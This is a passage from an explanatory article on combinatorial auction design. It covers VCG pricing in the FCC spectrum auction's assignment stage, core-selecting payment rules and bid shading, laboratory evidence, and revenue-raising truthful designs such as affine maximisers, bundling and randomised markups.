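The FCC had to raise enough money in the main stage to buy out some television stations, pay others to change channels and cover the cost of the auction. Money from the assignment stage did not count toward this total. If the main stage raised too little, the FCC had to try again with less spectrum. The first three attempts fell far short, as the table shows.

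| Attempt | Blocks for sale in most areas | Cost of buying out stations | Main-stage proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 9 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 8 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 7 | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The average price in the 40 largest areas also had to reach $1.25 per megahertz for each person covered. The fourth attempt fell short in the first round but met the minimum in the second, when T-Mobile asked for a third block in Los Angeles. The final average was $1.27. Ausubel and colleagues think that without T-Mobile's extra demand, the FCC might well have had to make a fifth attempt with fewer blocks.

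This gave the FCC a reason to keep assignment prices low. Suppose a company values a block in the worst position at 100 and expects the assignment stage to give it a position worth 5 more. If it expects to pay 3 for the better position, it can bid up to 102 in the main stage. If it expects to pay only 1, it can bid up to 104. Assignment bids are also voluntary, so companies know they can avoid paying more than the main-stage price, as the FCC pointed out in its guide to a later auction.

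Ausubel and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the choice of VCG, not as the FCC's stated reason. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) adds some support, noting that core prices could have avoided some of the zero payments but would have created practical difficulties in other stages.

If that was the FCC's aim, low revenue in the assignment stage was not a failure. The FCC may have recovered some of the missing $4.4 million through higher bids in the main stage. The amount depends on the bidders who set the main-stage prices. If the last company to drop out expected no benefit from cheap assignments, its rivals' expected savings would not have raised the price.

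The results do not show that VCG pricing helped the auction succeed. VCG and core revenue differed by only about 0.02% of main-stage proceeds, while the final average price exceeded the minimum by 1.6%. T-Mobile's extra block in Los Angeles alone cost $388 million, about 88 times that difference in revenue. The FCC could not have known in advance that so little money would be at stake, so choosing VCG was still a reasonable precaution.

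### How far to trust the bids

To study the core, researchers need to know what bidders are willing to pay. VCG bids are better evidence of this than bids in a first-price auction, where bidders have a reason to bid below their values. But the FCC ran 228 VCG auctions, starting with the most populous areas, and companies learned which blocks they had won before bidding in later rounds. A company that wanted the same frequencies in neighbouring areas could not know what a block was worth in the first area until it knew what it would win in the second. Truthful bidding, which is a best choice within a single VCG auction, therefore may not be a best choice across a series of them.

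Grouping areas reduced this problem. One group contained 22 areas, 21 of them in Wisconsin and Iowa, and each winner received the same blocks throughout the group.

Some companies may also have bid to make their rivals pay more. If Dish had bid $7 million for block G, it would still have received block A for nothing, but U.S. Cellular would have paid $3.9 million and T-Mobile $2.3 million. This would have been risky, because with any bid above $7.8 million Dish would have won block G and paid $7.8 million for it.

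To make such bids riskier, the FCC hid which arrangements were possible. Suppose one company has won four blocks in an area and another has won the other three. The first company can receive only ABCD or DEFG. If it saw only those two options, it could infer that it had a single rival with three blocks, so the FCC also let it bid on BCDE and CDEF, which it could not win. Ausubel and colleagues consider this more important under VCG than under core pricing, because VCG can let a bidder harm a rival at little or no cost to itself.

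On the other hand, missing bids could hide shortfalls, so the true number could be higher than 38. Rothkopf observed that VCG gives a bidder no reason to submit a bid that is sure to lose. In DeKalb and Kenosha, only Dish's losing bid shows that payments of zero were below the core minimum. If Dish had expected to lose and had not bid, those payments would have looked like a core outcome.

The auction shows that the zero-revenue outcome can occur with real bids, even without unusual preferences among the bidders. Dish wanted just one block, and the complementarity arose because two companies had to move at once to make room for it.

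The small total shortfall is harder to generalise. Bidders in the assignment stage had already won their blocks and were bidding only for better frequencies. If the FCC had used VCG to sell the licences, a similar failure could have cost it much more, because the bids would have included the full value of the spectrum. The main stage did not use VCG or full package bidding, so its results cannot show how large that loss would have been.

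Ausubel and colleagues conclude that core pricing is probably better when a regulator does not mind which stage the money comes from. The choice is likely to come up again, since the FCC (2026) has proposed another auction with a main stage and an assignment stage, tentatively starting in April 2027. Core prices would have raised 140.3 million dollars from the 2017 bids. But a company can sometimes gain under core pricing by bidding less than its true value, so the FCC would probably have received different bids, and the figure is not a forecast of what core prices would have raised in practice.

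## Charging core prices instead: more revenue on paper, weaker incentives

A *core-selecting auction* picks the same winners as VCG would from the same bids, but charges them enough that no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. For any given set of bids, it raises at least as much as VCG, and sometimes far more. But a winner's own bid affects its price, so bidders have a reason to bid below their values, and the seller may end up with less than VCG would have raised.

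### How to calculate core prices

Robert Day and S. Raghavan published a practical method in 2007. Day and Peter Cramton later proposed the rule in step 5 for dividing the total. The steps below use the original two-licence auction, in which bidder 1 offers 2 billion dollars for the pair and bidders 2 and 3 each offer 2 billion for a single licence.

1. Find the allocation with the greatest total bid. Bidders 2 and 3 win.
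2. Calculate the VCG payments. Both are zero.
3. Write down a constraint for each group that includes the seller. The winners outside the group must pay, in total, at least the value the group could create minus the value its members already receive. The seller and bidder 1 could create 2 billion and bidder 1 receives nothing, so bidders 2 and 3 must pay at least 2 billion between them.
4. Find the smallest total payment that meets every constraint without charging any winner more than its bid. This is 2 billion.
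5. Among the ways of dividing that total, choose the one closest to the VCG payments. Bidders 2 and 3 pay 1 billion each.

The number of groups doubles with every extra bidder and passes a million with 20 bidders. Day and Raghavan's algorithm avoids listing them all. It starts from the VCG payments, finds the group with the most to gain by blocking, adds that group's constraint and recalculates the payments. It repeats these steps until no group can block.

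Step 5 is one of several ways to divide the total. In *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Baranov (2010) compare several rules in an auction with two *local* bidders, who want one item each, and a *global* bidder, who wants only the pair. The local bidders offer 6 and 8, and they win because their combined offer exceeds the global bidder's 10.

| Rule | How it sets payments | Local bidder 1 | Local bidder 2 | Revenue |
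|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Loss caused to the others | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Nearest-VCG | Core minimum, as close as possible to VCG | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Proxy | Core minimum, split equally unless a share exceeds a bid | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Proportional | Core minimum, split in proportion to bids | 4.29 | 5.71 | 10 |
| First-price | Each winner pays its bid | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Core prices also make false names less attractive. The firm that used two names to bid 2 billion for each licence got both for nothing under VCG. At core prices, it would pay 2 billion for the pair, which is worth only 1 billion to it.

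*Core-selecting package auctions* proves that, among auctions that choose the allocation with the greatest total bid, the core-selecting ones are exactly those in which a bidder using several names can never earn more than its VCG profit under one name. This is because, in the core, no set of bidders can jointly earn more than the value that would be lost if they all left. That lost value equals the VCG profit of a single firm bidding on behalf of the whole set.

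### Why bidders shade their bids

Suppose local bidder 1 lowers its bid from 6 to 5 in the example above. It still wins, and its VCG payment is still 2, but local bidder 2's VCG payment rises from 4 to 5. The nearest-VCG rule therefore charges the two bidders 3.50 and 6.50 instead of 4 and 6. Local bidder 1 saves 50 cents for each dollar it takes off its bid, and local bidder 2 pays the difference.

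If local bidder 1 knew the other bids, it would bid and pay just over 2. It can't do better under any core-selecting rule, because its VCG profit is the most it can earn in the core. The most a bidder can gain by misreporting is therefore its core payment minus its VCG payment. *Core-selecting package auctions* argues on this basis for charging only the core minimum. In the example, the two bidders' possible gains add up to 4 under any rule that charges the core minimum, but to 8 under first-price payment.

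If both local bidders bid below their values, the items can go to the global bidder even when the local bidders value them more. For example, if they bid 2.50 and 4.50, the global bidder wins, although the items are worth 14 to the local bidders together and 10 to the global bidder.

When bidders know one another's values, they can avoid this. In the two-licence auction, bidders 2 and 3 could each bid 1 billion. If ties go to them, neither could gain by changing its bid, and the seller would still receive 2 billion. These bids are an equilibrium under every core-selecting rule. But bidders who don't know one another's values must guess how far below their own values they can bid without losing.

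*The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott, 2018) points out that core prices can also reward bids above value. Suppose bidder 2 in the two-licence auction bids 3 billion for the pair, although a second licence is worth nothing to it. Bidders 2 and 3 still win one licence each, but bidder 3 now has to outbid bidder 2's offer for the pair, which raises bidder 3's VCG payment from 0 to 1 billion. The nearest-VCG rule then charges bidder 2 only 0.5 billion and bidder 3 1.5 billion.

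### No auction can guarantee core outcomes

A core-selecting auction guarantees an outcome in the core relative to the bids, but whether that outcome is also in the core relative to true values depends on how people bid. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, proved that an auction can guarantee a core outcome relative to true values in equilibrium only if it gives every participant the same profit as VCG. So if the VCG outcome is sometimes outside the core, no auction can provide that guarantee.

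An earlier section reached the same conclusion for truthful auctions. Goeree and Lien require only that each bidder's strategy be its best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others. They assume that bidders' values are statistically independent, that a bidder might have zero values, and that the sets of possible values are convex. The proof has four steps:

1. A core outcome is efficient, so the auction must choose the same winners as VCG.
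2. Two auctions that always choose the same winners give a bidder the same expected profit, apart from a constant. The constant is zero here, because a bidder with zero values earns nothing in either auction.
3. A bidder's VCG profit is the most it can earn in the core, so the auction never gives it more than VCG does.
4. A profit that is never higher than the VCG profit, but has the same average, must equal it in practically every case.

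When bidders' possible values include all additive ones, an auction with this guarantee exists only if the items are substitutes for every bidder, and that auction must match VCG.

The theorem also matters when items are substitutes. Suppose two bidders compete for four identical units, and each values successive units at roughly 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under VCG, each wins two units and pays about 3 in total, or 1.50 per unit. But a market-clearing price must be at least 2, or both bidders would want a third unit. That price is in the core but gives the bidders less profit than VCG, so no auction can always produce such prices in equilibrium. A seller who switches from VCG to a uniform market price should therefore expect bidders to shade their bids even without complements.

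Since no rule can keep every outcome in the true core, the practical question is how far bids will fall. (*Core-competitive Auctions* keeps bids truthful and aims for a share of core revenue, an approach that a later section covers.)

### How much bidders shade in the standard model

Goeree and Lien work out the equilibrium of the nearest-VCG rule for two local bidders and one global bidder. The bidders' values are independent and uniformly distributed, from 0 to 1 for each local bidder and from 0 to 2 for the global bidder. The global bidder's bid doesn't affect its price, so it bids truthfully.

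Suppose local bidder 1 has value v and bids b. Raising its bid by a small amount ε has two effects:

- It may turn a loss into a win. The probability is ε/2, and a bidder who only just wins pays its own bid, so the expected gain is (ε/2)(v − b).
- It raises the payment by ε/2 in cases where the local bidders would have won anyway and the global bidder's offer exceeds b. The probability of this is half the other local bidder's average bid, so the expected cost is (ε/4) × (average bid).

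The two effects balance when v − b is half the other bidder's average bid. Every local bidder therefore bids the same amount α below its value, or zero if its value is less than α. The average bid is then (1 − α)²/2. Setting α equal to half that average gives α = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

With these bids, average revenue is 0.533, about 9% less than the 0.583 under VCG, even though the rule was designed to raise revenue. The rule also achieves 98% of the total value that VCG does. By Goeree and Lien's measure, its outcomes are on average 26% further from the true core than VCG outcomes.

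### When the local bidders have similar values

Ausubel and Baranov found the same 9% gap in separate work, but they argue that independent values are unrealistic. In a spectrum auction, for example, the local bidders might be two firms planning to use the same technology in different regions. In their model, the local bidders' values are identical with some probability and independent otherwise, and the bidders don't know which case applies. The table shows average revenue in equilibrium.

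| Rule | Never identical | Identical half the time | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.583 | 0.542 | 0.500 |
| Nearest-VCG | 0.533 | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| Proxy | 0.536 | 0.585 | 0.667 |
| First-price | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.541 |

VCG revenue falls because both local bidders now have high values more often, and each one's bid reduces the other's payment most when both values are high.

The proxy rule improves because the local bidders have less chance to free-ride. Under this rule, the higher local bidder's price doesn't depend on its own bid, while a much lower local bidder pays its full bid. When values are independent, a local bidder with a value below about 0.37 bids zero and hopes the other will outbid the global bidder alone. When values are identical, a local bidder with a low value knows the other's value is equally low, and truthful bidding by both is an equilibrium. Revenue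 is then a third higher than under VCG, and every outcome is efficient and in the true core.

This result does not contradict Goeree and Lien's theorem, which assumes independent values. It also depends on which equilibrium the local bidders play. In another equilibrium, one local bidder bids truthfully, the other always bids zero, and revenue averages only 0.417, less than under VCG.

The reversal is also much weaker for the nearest-VCG rule, the one governments mostly use. Ausubel and Baranov's formulas imply that the proxy rule raises more revenue than VCG once the probability of identical values exceeds about 0.28. For the nearest-VCG rule, the threshold is about 0.78, and even when values are always identical, it raises only 4% more than VCG.

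Their efficiency figures look much worse than Goeree and Lien's because the two papers measure different things. With independent values, the wrong side wins about 16% of the time under the nearest-VCG rule. These mistakes usually happen when the two sides' values are close, so only 2% of the total value is lost.

The ranking also depends on how strong the local bidders are. If their values are distributed like the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, both the nearest-VCG and the proxy rule raise more than VCG at every level of correlation. With independent values, the nearest-VCG rule would raise about 0.668 and VCG 0.639. If low local values are more common, VCG's advantage grows. Free-riding gets worse when there are more local bidders and each is needed to outbid the global bidder, but local bidders compete harder when they have direct rivals for the same item.

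Theory therefore gives no general answer to which auction raises more revenue. Core prices look best when the local bidders are strong or have high values at the same time, because VCG would then do especially badly.

### Laboratory experiments

Core prices have done better in the laboratory than the equilibrium model predicts. Heczko and colleagues found higher revenue and more core outcomes than under VCG, with a similar share of efficient allocations. This was true even with independent values, where theory predicts the opposite. Participants responded to the incentives to shade and overbid, but less strongly than predicted.

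In *Auctions For Complements*, Marszalec (2016) tested four kinds of auction on Oxford students in four sessions of 18 to 30 participants each. Local values ranged from 0 to 100 and global values from 0 to 200. The computer matched participants at random each round, and they could not communicate. In two of the sessions, participants could bid above their values. The table shows the results from those two sessions, based on 140 auctions under each rule, next to Ausubel and Baranov's predictions on the same scale. The proxy results come from separate sessions.

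| Rule | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue | Share of possible value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 58.3 | 67.6 | 88.9% |
| Nearest-VCG (Marszalec's version) | 50.0 | 68.2 | 97.7% |
| Proxy | 53.6 | 77.0 | 94.9% |
| First-price | 54.7 | 91.5 | 97.5% |

Marszalec's version of the nearest-VCG rule uses negative VCG payments when the formula produces them. This changes how the local bidders split the payment and slightly lowers predicted revenue.

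The first-price auction raised significantly more revenue than the other three rules, which did not differ significantly from one another. Its participants drew the lowest values, so high draws do not explain the result. Bidders bid more than predicted under almost every rule, and few of those with low values bid zero.

VCG did worst on efficiency, mainly because local bidders often bid far above their values. Of 280 local bids, 79 exceeded the bidder's value by more than 50. When Marszalec banned bids above value, the typical local bid fell by 20 to 30 points under VCG but hardly changed under the other rules. He interprets the overbidding as attempted collusion, since two local bidders who both bid 200 always win and pay nothing. Pairs managed this in only five of the 140 auctions. On average, local bidders would have earned more by bidding truthfully.

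Inexperience may also have contributed. Every session began with the VCG auction, so participants had some practice before they bid under the other rules. The results are therefore better evidence that VCG is fragile with new bidders than that experienced firms would bid so badly.

Core prices also did better than VCG in other experiments. Kazumori's *Core-Selecting Auctions* tested a design with an ascending stage followed by core pricing. According to Marszalec, this design outperformed VCG, and in a later experiment by Kazumori with a single round of bids, the proxy rule raised more revenue than VCG.

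Marszalec suggests that governments reconsider first-price package auctions, which are much easier to explain. London has used them for bus routes, and Norway used one to sell spectrum in 2013. However, these experiments all used simple packages and modest stakes, and a company bidding billions can hire advisers to work out how far below its true value to bid.

### Core prices in real auctions

Governments have raised many billions of dollars from core-selecting spectrum auctions, according to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*. The UK had held two by 2010. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to sell landing slots at New York's three airports with the nearest-VCG rule, but a lawsuit by the airline industry stopped the sales.

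Canada's core-selecting auctions for regional spectrum licences raised 5.27 billion Canadian dollars in 2014 and 755 million in 2015. Unusually, the regulator published the bids, so researchers can calculate what VCG would have charged for the same bids. The difference would measure how the payment rule affected revenue with the bids held fixed, but not how much less Canada would have earned from a VCG auction, because companies had reason to shade their bids under the core rule and might have bid more under VCG.

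### When bidders also have something to sell

Core prices are harder to justify when bidders can sell as well as buy, because the VCG outcome can then be outside the core even with a single kind of good. Suppose an auctioneer is selling one licence. One firm already owns an identical licence, which it values at 1, and three other firms each want one licence, which they value at 10, 8 and 5. The efficient outcome gives the two licences to the firms with values of 10 and 8.

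Under VCG, each of those firms pays 5, because it prevents the firm with a value of 5 from getting a licence. The owner receives 8, because without its licence the firm with a value of 8 would get nothing. The auctioneer is left with 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. The auctioneer and the first firm would both have been better off if the auctioneer had sold its own licence to that firm for 4 and ignored everyone else.

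The auctioneer loses money here by financing a trade that the firms could have made without it. Rostek and Yoder show that this is the main obstacle to core outcomes in such auctions. In their model, which has divisible goods, an auction can guarantee a core outcome if bidders meet two conditions:

- Before the auction, an extra unit of any given good is worth the same to every bidder.
- Bidders have similar enough patterns of substitution between goods. Mathematically, the matrices of second derivatives of their value functions must share a set of eigenvectors.

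Under the second condition, the goods can be regrouped into packages that are substitutes for every bidder, even if the goods themselves are complements. The first condition ensures that bidders only buy these packages, so the auction works like an ordinary sale.

The auctioneer could also sell such packages separately. In Rostek and Yoder's example, licences for Chicago and New York are complements. The auctioneer could sell one licence that covers both cities and another that lets its holder exchange some spectrum in Chicago for some in New York. If bidders have the same substitution patterns, separate VCG auctions for these two products give the same result as a single VCG package auction.

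These conditions are least likely to hold when an auction is meant to correct a poor existing allocation, for example by moving spectrum from television stations to mobile companies, because bidders then start with very different values for an extra unit.

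## Keeping bids truthful while raising revenue: reserves, bundles and weighted VCG

Core prices keep the efficient winners but give bidders a reason to bid below their true values. A seller can instead try to raise revenue while keeping bids truthful, accepting that some items will go to the wrong bidder or stay unsold. With one item, the seller can do this by setting a reserve price. With several items, the best method is much harder to find. *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (2015) described the revenue-maximising auction as unknown even for two bidders and two items. Researchers therefore look for good auctions within families that are truthful by construction.

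### Weights and bonuses

The main such family is the *affine maximiser*. Before the bidding, the seller sets a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a bonus λ(x) for each possible allocation x. The auction picks the allocation x* with the highest score:

score(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(x) + λ(x)

Let S₋ᵢ(x) be the score without bidder i's term. In the formula given by Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, bidder i pays

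pᵢ = [max S₋ᵢ(x) − S₋ᵢ(x*)] / wᵢ

If every weight is 1 and every bonus is 0, this is VCG. As under VCG, bids stay truthful because bidder i's profit times wᵢ equals the score of the chosen allocation, computed with i's true values, minus a term that i cannot influence.

Giving a weak bidder's bids more weight can raise the price a strong bidder pays. For example, the phone company values a licence at between 100 and 200 and faces a newcomer that values it at between 0 and 10. If the newcomer has a weight of 10, its bid of 5 counts as 50, so the company pays 50. The company still always wins, but average revenue rises from 5 to 50. A reserve price also fits the formula, as a bonus added to the outcome in which the seller keeps the item.

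In the two-licence auction, suppose the seller adds a bonus of b billion dollars to the score for giving both licences to bidder 1. That allocation now scores 2 + b, while giving one licence each to bidders 2 and 3 scores 4. If b is between 0 and 2, bidders 2 and 3 still win. Without bidder 2's value, the best score would be 2 + b, and bidder 3 contributes 2 to the winning score, so bidder 2 pays b. Bidder 3 pays the same, so revenue is 2b. A bonus of 1 billion raises the core minimum of 2 billion, and a bonus just below 2 billion raises nearly the full value of 4 billion.

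But the seller has to fix the bonus before seeing the bids. In the table, bidder 1's value for the pair stays at 2, while the value of a licence to each of the other two bidders varies. The last column is for a reserve of 0.9 per licence instead of the bonus.

| Value to bidders 2 and 3 | VCG revenue | Winner with a bonus of 1 | Revenue with a bonus of 1 | Revenue with a reserve of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
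| 2.0 | 0 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | Bidder 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | Bidder 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | Bidder 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

When the other two bidders each value a licence at 1.4 billion or 1.2 billion, the bonus makes bidder 1 win even though the other two value the licences more in total. At 1.2 billion, total value falls from 2.4 billion to 2 billion, and the seller also earns less. When bidder 1 would have won anyway, the bonus is a discount of 1 billion.

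The reserve looks safer here only because 1.8 is just below bidder 1's offer. If bidder 1 offered 1.7 and the others 0.8 each, the reserve would leave both licences unsold, while VCG would sell the pair for 1.6. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* also points out that reserves don't guarantee a competitive price. If every value in the first row were 100 times higher, the reserve would still raise 1.8 billion, even though a losing bidder had offered 200 billion.

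### Two items and known odds

A seller who knows how likely different values are can calculate the best reserves and bonuses in simple cases. In *Mixed Bundling Auctions*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2006) studied bidders with additive values and gave extra weight to allocations that keep items together. They proved that some auction of this kind always earns more than either separate efficient auctions or selling everything as one lot.

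Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Mixed-bundling auctions with reserve prices*, added reserves. Their auction has a reserve for each of two items and a bonus for any allocation that gives both to the same bidder. Suppose the reserves are 0.6 each, the bonus is 0.3, and a rival bids 0.3 for each item. A bidder can then buy either item for 0.6 or both for 0.9. A bidder who values each item at 0.5 buys the pair, but would have bought neither item separately.

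Tang and Sandholm derived a formula for expected revenue and solved for the best settings. They compared the result with other auctions for two bidders with independent values between 0 and 1. They varied the distribution of the first item's value and kept the second's uniform.

| Auction | First item uniform | First item usually high | First item usually low |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.533 |
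| Separate sales with the best reserves | 0.833 | 1.001 | 0.672 |
| One lot with the best reserve | 0.839 | 1.002 | 0.688 |
| Reserves and a bundling bonus | 0.871 | 1.037 | 0.709 |

The combined auction earns 20% to 33% more than VCG. Most of the gain comes from reserves. In the uniform case, they account for 0.167 of the total gain of 0.204, while the best bonus without reserves earns only 0.786. The settings don't need to be exact, since rounding them to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 still earns 0.870.

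These bidders have additive values, so VCG's revenue is low here because there are only two bidders, as it would be in a single-item sale. We can learn little about complements from these results.

The wider family of affine maximisers is hard to search. An earlier computer search had found only 0.860 in the uniform case, even though the family includes Tang and Sandholm's auction. When they restarted one of the search algorithms from that auction, it reached 0.872.

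### Bundling first, then running VCG

*Computational Bundling for Auctions* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2015) gives several reasons why sellers may not want a revenue-maximising auction. It may favour some bidders over others or choose winners partly at random, and it is hard to understand. It also requires the seller to know how likely every combination of package values is. Ten items can form 1,023 packages, so even with just two possible values for each package, one bidder could have 2¹⁰²³ sets of values.

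Some of these designs avoid accusations of favouritism. In the original two-licence example, a bonus for giving both licences to *any* one bidder would raise the same 2b without singling out bidder 1, although it would still favour bidders who want the pair. Weights are harder to defend because they raise revenue only by treating bidders differently.

In Kroer and Sandholm's own proposal, the seller makes a single forecast of each bid, groups the items into fixed bundles, and runs an ordinary VCG auction for the bundles. The rules are the same for every bidder and involve no randomness.

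Suppose one bidder offers 10 for item X and another offers 8 for item Y. Under VCG, each wins their item and both pay nothing. If the seller bundles the items, the two bidders compete and the seller gets 8, but total value falls from 18 to 10.

Kroer and Sandholm limit how much forecast errors can affect revenue. With n bidders, if one bid differs from its forecast by some amount, VCG revenue from a given set of bundles changes by at most n − 1 times that amount. A reserve set exactly at the forecast loses the sale if the bidder's value is even slightly lower, but a sensible seller would set it lower to allow for error. For example, reserves of 8 for X and 6 for Y would raise 14 and preserve the full value of 18, and the sales would still go through if the forecasts were 2 too high.

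Kroer and Sandholm tested the method on simulated package bids from a standard test suite. With five times as many bids as items, the best bundles raised average revenue by 0% to 9% over VCG, depending on the type of auction and the number of items. The seller then collected 82% to 92% of the total value. With fewer bids, VCG often raised nothing, while bundling usually raised at least half the total value.

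The program chose the bundles using the actual bids, so these gains assume perfect forecasts. But Kroer and Sandholm think the simulated bids exaggerate competition, which would make the gains from bundling look too small.

Even with the best choice of bundles, an extra bidder can lower revenue. In one of their examples, bidder 1 offers 10 for X and Y together, bidder 2 offers 4 for X, and bidder 3 offers 5 for Y. Bidder 1 wins and pays 9. If a fourth bidder offers 7 for X, no bundling can raise more than 8.

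### Learning the settings from data

A seller with enough data can use a computer to choose the weights and bonuses. Sun and colleagues compared VCG with affine maximisers designed by neural networks. The program draws bidders' values from a simulated market, calculates the auction's revenue, and adjusts the allocations on offer, the weights and the bonuses to increase that revenue. Training ends before the real bidding starts, so bidders cannot influence the settings and still cannot gain by misreporting their values.

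One weakness of affine maximisers is that a higher rival bid can never lower a winner's payment. Suppose two bidders' values for an item always add up to 1. If bidder 2 bids 0.2, the seller can infer that bidder 1 would pay up to 0.8, but if bidder 2 bids 0.4, bidder 1 would pay only up to 0.6. The ideal price for bidder 1 therefore falls as bidder 2's bid rises. Sun and colleagues prove that when values are correlated, affine maximisers that do not use chance can earn an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible revenue.

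Their remedy is an extra charge for each bidder that depends only on the other bids. Bidders still have no reason to lie, but the charge can leave a bidder with a loss, which happened in 0.5% to 4% of the simulated cases. Sun and colleagues let such a bidder withdraw without paying, and the last column below includes these withdrawals. The simulation divides a total value for each item among the bidders, so when one bidder's value is high, the others' values tend to be low.

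| Bidders and items | Correlation | VCG | Learned affine maximiser | With the extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Strong | 0.270 | 0.748 | 0.826 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | Strong | 1.757 | 3.136 | 3.562 |
| 5 bidders, 5 items | Strong | 0.941 | 1.212 | 1.308 |
| 5 bidders, 5 items | Weaker | 0.938 | 1.024 | 1.033 |

With two bidders, learning nearly triples VCG revenue even without the extra charge. With five bidders and weaker correlation, it adds only 9%.

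The learned auctions in this comparison may choose winners by lottery, a feature that Kroer and Sandholm expect sellers to reject. *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition* (2024) trains auctions that never use lotteries, and reports that in large sales they earn more than randomised and deterministic alternatives.

The objection about unequal treatment remains. Sun and colleagues warn that two bidders with identical values may face different prices, depending on what others bid. Bidders who understand the system might also collude to lower the extra charges.

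The training takes a lot of data. Each of the 32,000 training rounds used at least 1,024 simulated auctions, and the test values came from the same simulated market. An advertising platform might collect enough real bids for this, but a government that sells spectrum every few years could not.

Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2025), in *Increasing Revenue in Efficient Combinatorial Auctions by Learning to Generate Artificial Competition*, note that finding the best affine maximiser from past bids can take exponentially many samples, and propose a design that needs far fewer. The auction picks the efficient winners, but calculates each winner's price as if an artificial competitor had taken its place. This competitor can depend on past bids and on everyone else's current bids, but not on the winner's own. A winner can refuse a price above its bid, in which case its items stay unsold.

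For example, in the two-licence auction, the seller could give bidders 2 and 3 each an artificial competitor who offers half of bidder 1's bid for a single licence. Each would pay 1 billion, so revenue would equal the core minimum of 2 billion. Unlike a fixed reserve, these prices would rise with bidder 1's offer. But suppose a licence is worth 0.6 billion to bidder 2 and 1.8 billion to bidder 3. Bidder 2 would not pay 1 billion, so one licence would stay unsold and the seller would collect only 1.4 billion, from bidder 3. VCG would have sold both licences for 1.6 billion. Balcan and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the best auction of this type when bidders' values are independent, but they report no revenue figures from real or simulated sales.

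### What a seller can guarantee without any knowledge

All of these methods require some information about bidders' values. *Resilient Mechanisms For Truly Combinatorial Auctions* (Micali and Valiant, 2008) studies how much revenue a truthful auction can guarantee without such information.

Their benchmark is the greatest total value that the bidders could get without the *star* bidder, the one who places the highest value on any single package. With one item, this is the second-highest value, which is also VCG revenue. They leave out the star because a truthful auction can't guarantee any fixed share of its value. If one bidder's value is far higher than everyone else's, the other bids don't indicate how much to charge that bidder.

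Let μ be the number of bidders or the number of items, whichever is smaller, and let c be the number above 2 that solves e^(c−2) = cμ. The auction then works as follows:

1. Find the VCG winners and prices.
2. Draw a random markup factor α. With probability 1/(c − 1), α is 0. Otherwise α = eʳ, where r is equally likely to be anywhere from −(c − 2) to 0.
3. Raise each winner's price by α times W₋ᵢ, the greatest total value the others could reach without it.
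4. Sell to each winner whose bid exceeds its new price. The other winners pay nothing, and their items stay unsold.

The seller doesn't know the right markup, so the auction draws it at random from values spanning different orders of magnitude. In the two-licence auction, c is about 4.1 and W₋ᵢ is 2 billion for each winner, so each pays 2α billion, which it can always afford. Since α averages about 0.28, expected revenue is about 1.13 billion, compared with zero under VCG.

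Micali and Valiant prove that expected revenue is at least 1/c of the benchmark, and that no truthful auction can guarantee more than 1/(H − 1) of it, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ. Both c and H grow roughly like the natural logarithm of μ, so for very large auctions the two bounds are nearly the same.

The proof of the upper bound uses μ bidders who each want a different item. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/μ. If the seller charges 1/j, the bidder buys with probability j/μ, so expected revenue is 1/μ at any of these prices. The expected revenue of a truthful auction from all μ bidders together is therefore at most 1. But their total value averages H, and removing the star lowers it by at most 1, so the benchmark averages at least H − 1.

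| Smaller of bidders and items (μ) | Guaranteed share of the benchmark | Upper bound for any truthful auction | Upper bound without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 52% | 11% |
| 100 | 11% | 24% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0.0001% |

Micali and Valiant (2008), in *Revenue in Truly Combinatorial Auctions and Adversarial Mechanism Design*, imagine a reforming government that sells its timber, oil, diamonds and other resources in one auction. With fewer than 299 goods, their mechanism guarantees expected revenue of more than 10% of what the resources are worth to the bidders other than the star. If that value were 100 billion dollars, the government could expect at least 10 billion.

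If some bidders collude, revenue is still at least 1/c of the benchmark for the independent bidders alone. This gives no protection if only one bidder is independent, because that bidder is then the star. In the two-licence auction with colluding losers, bidder 1 is the only independent bidder, so the guarantee is zero. The random markup would still discourage their scheme. If bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 billion, they would each pay about 0.57 billion on average for a licence worth 0.5 billion to them.

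This protection sacrifices much of the revenue when competition is already working. With one item and bids of 10 and 8, VCG always sells the item for 8. Micali and Valiant's auction sells it for 8 only 47% of the time. Otherwise the markup pushes the price above 10 and the item stays unsold, so expected revenue is about 3.7. The auction makes sense only for a seller who knows almost nothing about the bidders and fears revenue near zero.

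Micali and Valiant conclude that a seller who wants a better guarantee must either use special knowledge about the bidders or accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. *Core-competitive Auctions* instead studies how to guarantee a share of the core minimum in a more specific problem, where an advertising space can hold either one image or k text ads. This resembles the two-licence auction, with the image advertiser as bidder 1. A truthful randomised auction can guarantee a share of the core minimum that shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(ln k), and no truthful auction can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

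## Advertising slots: VCG against the generalised second-price auction

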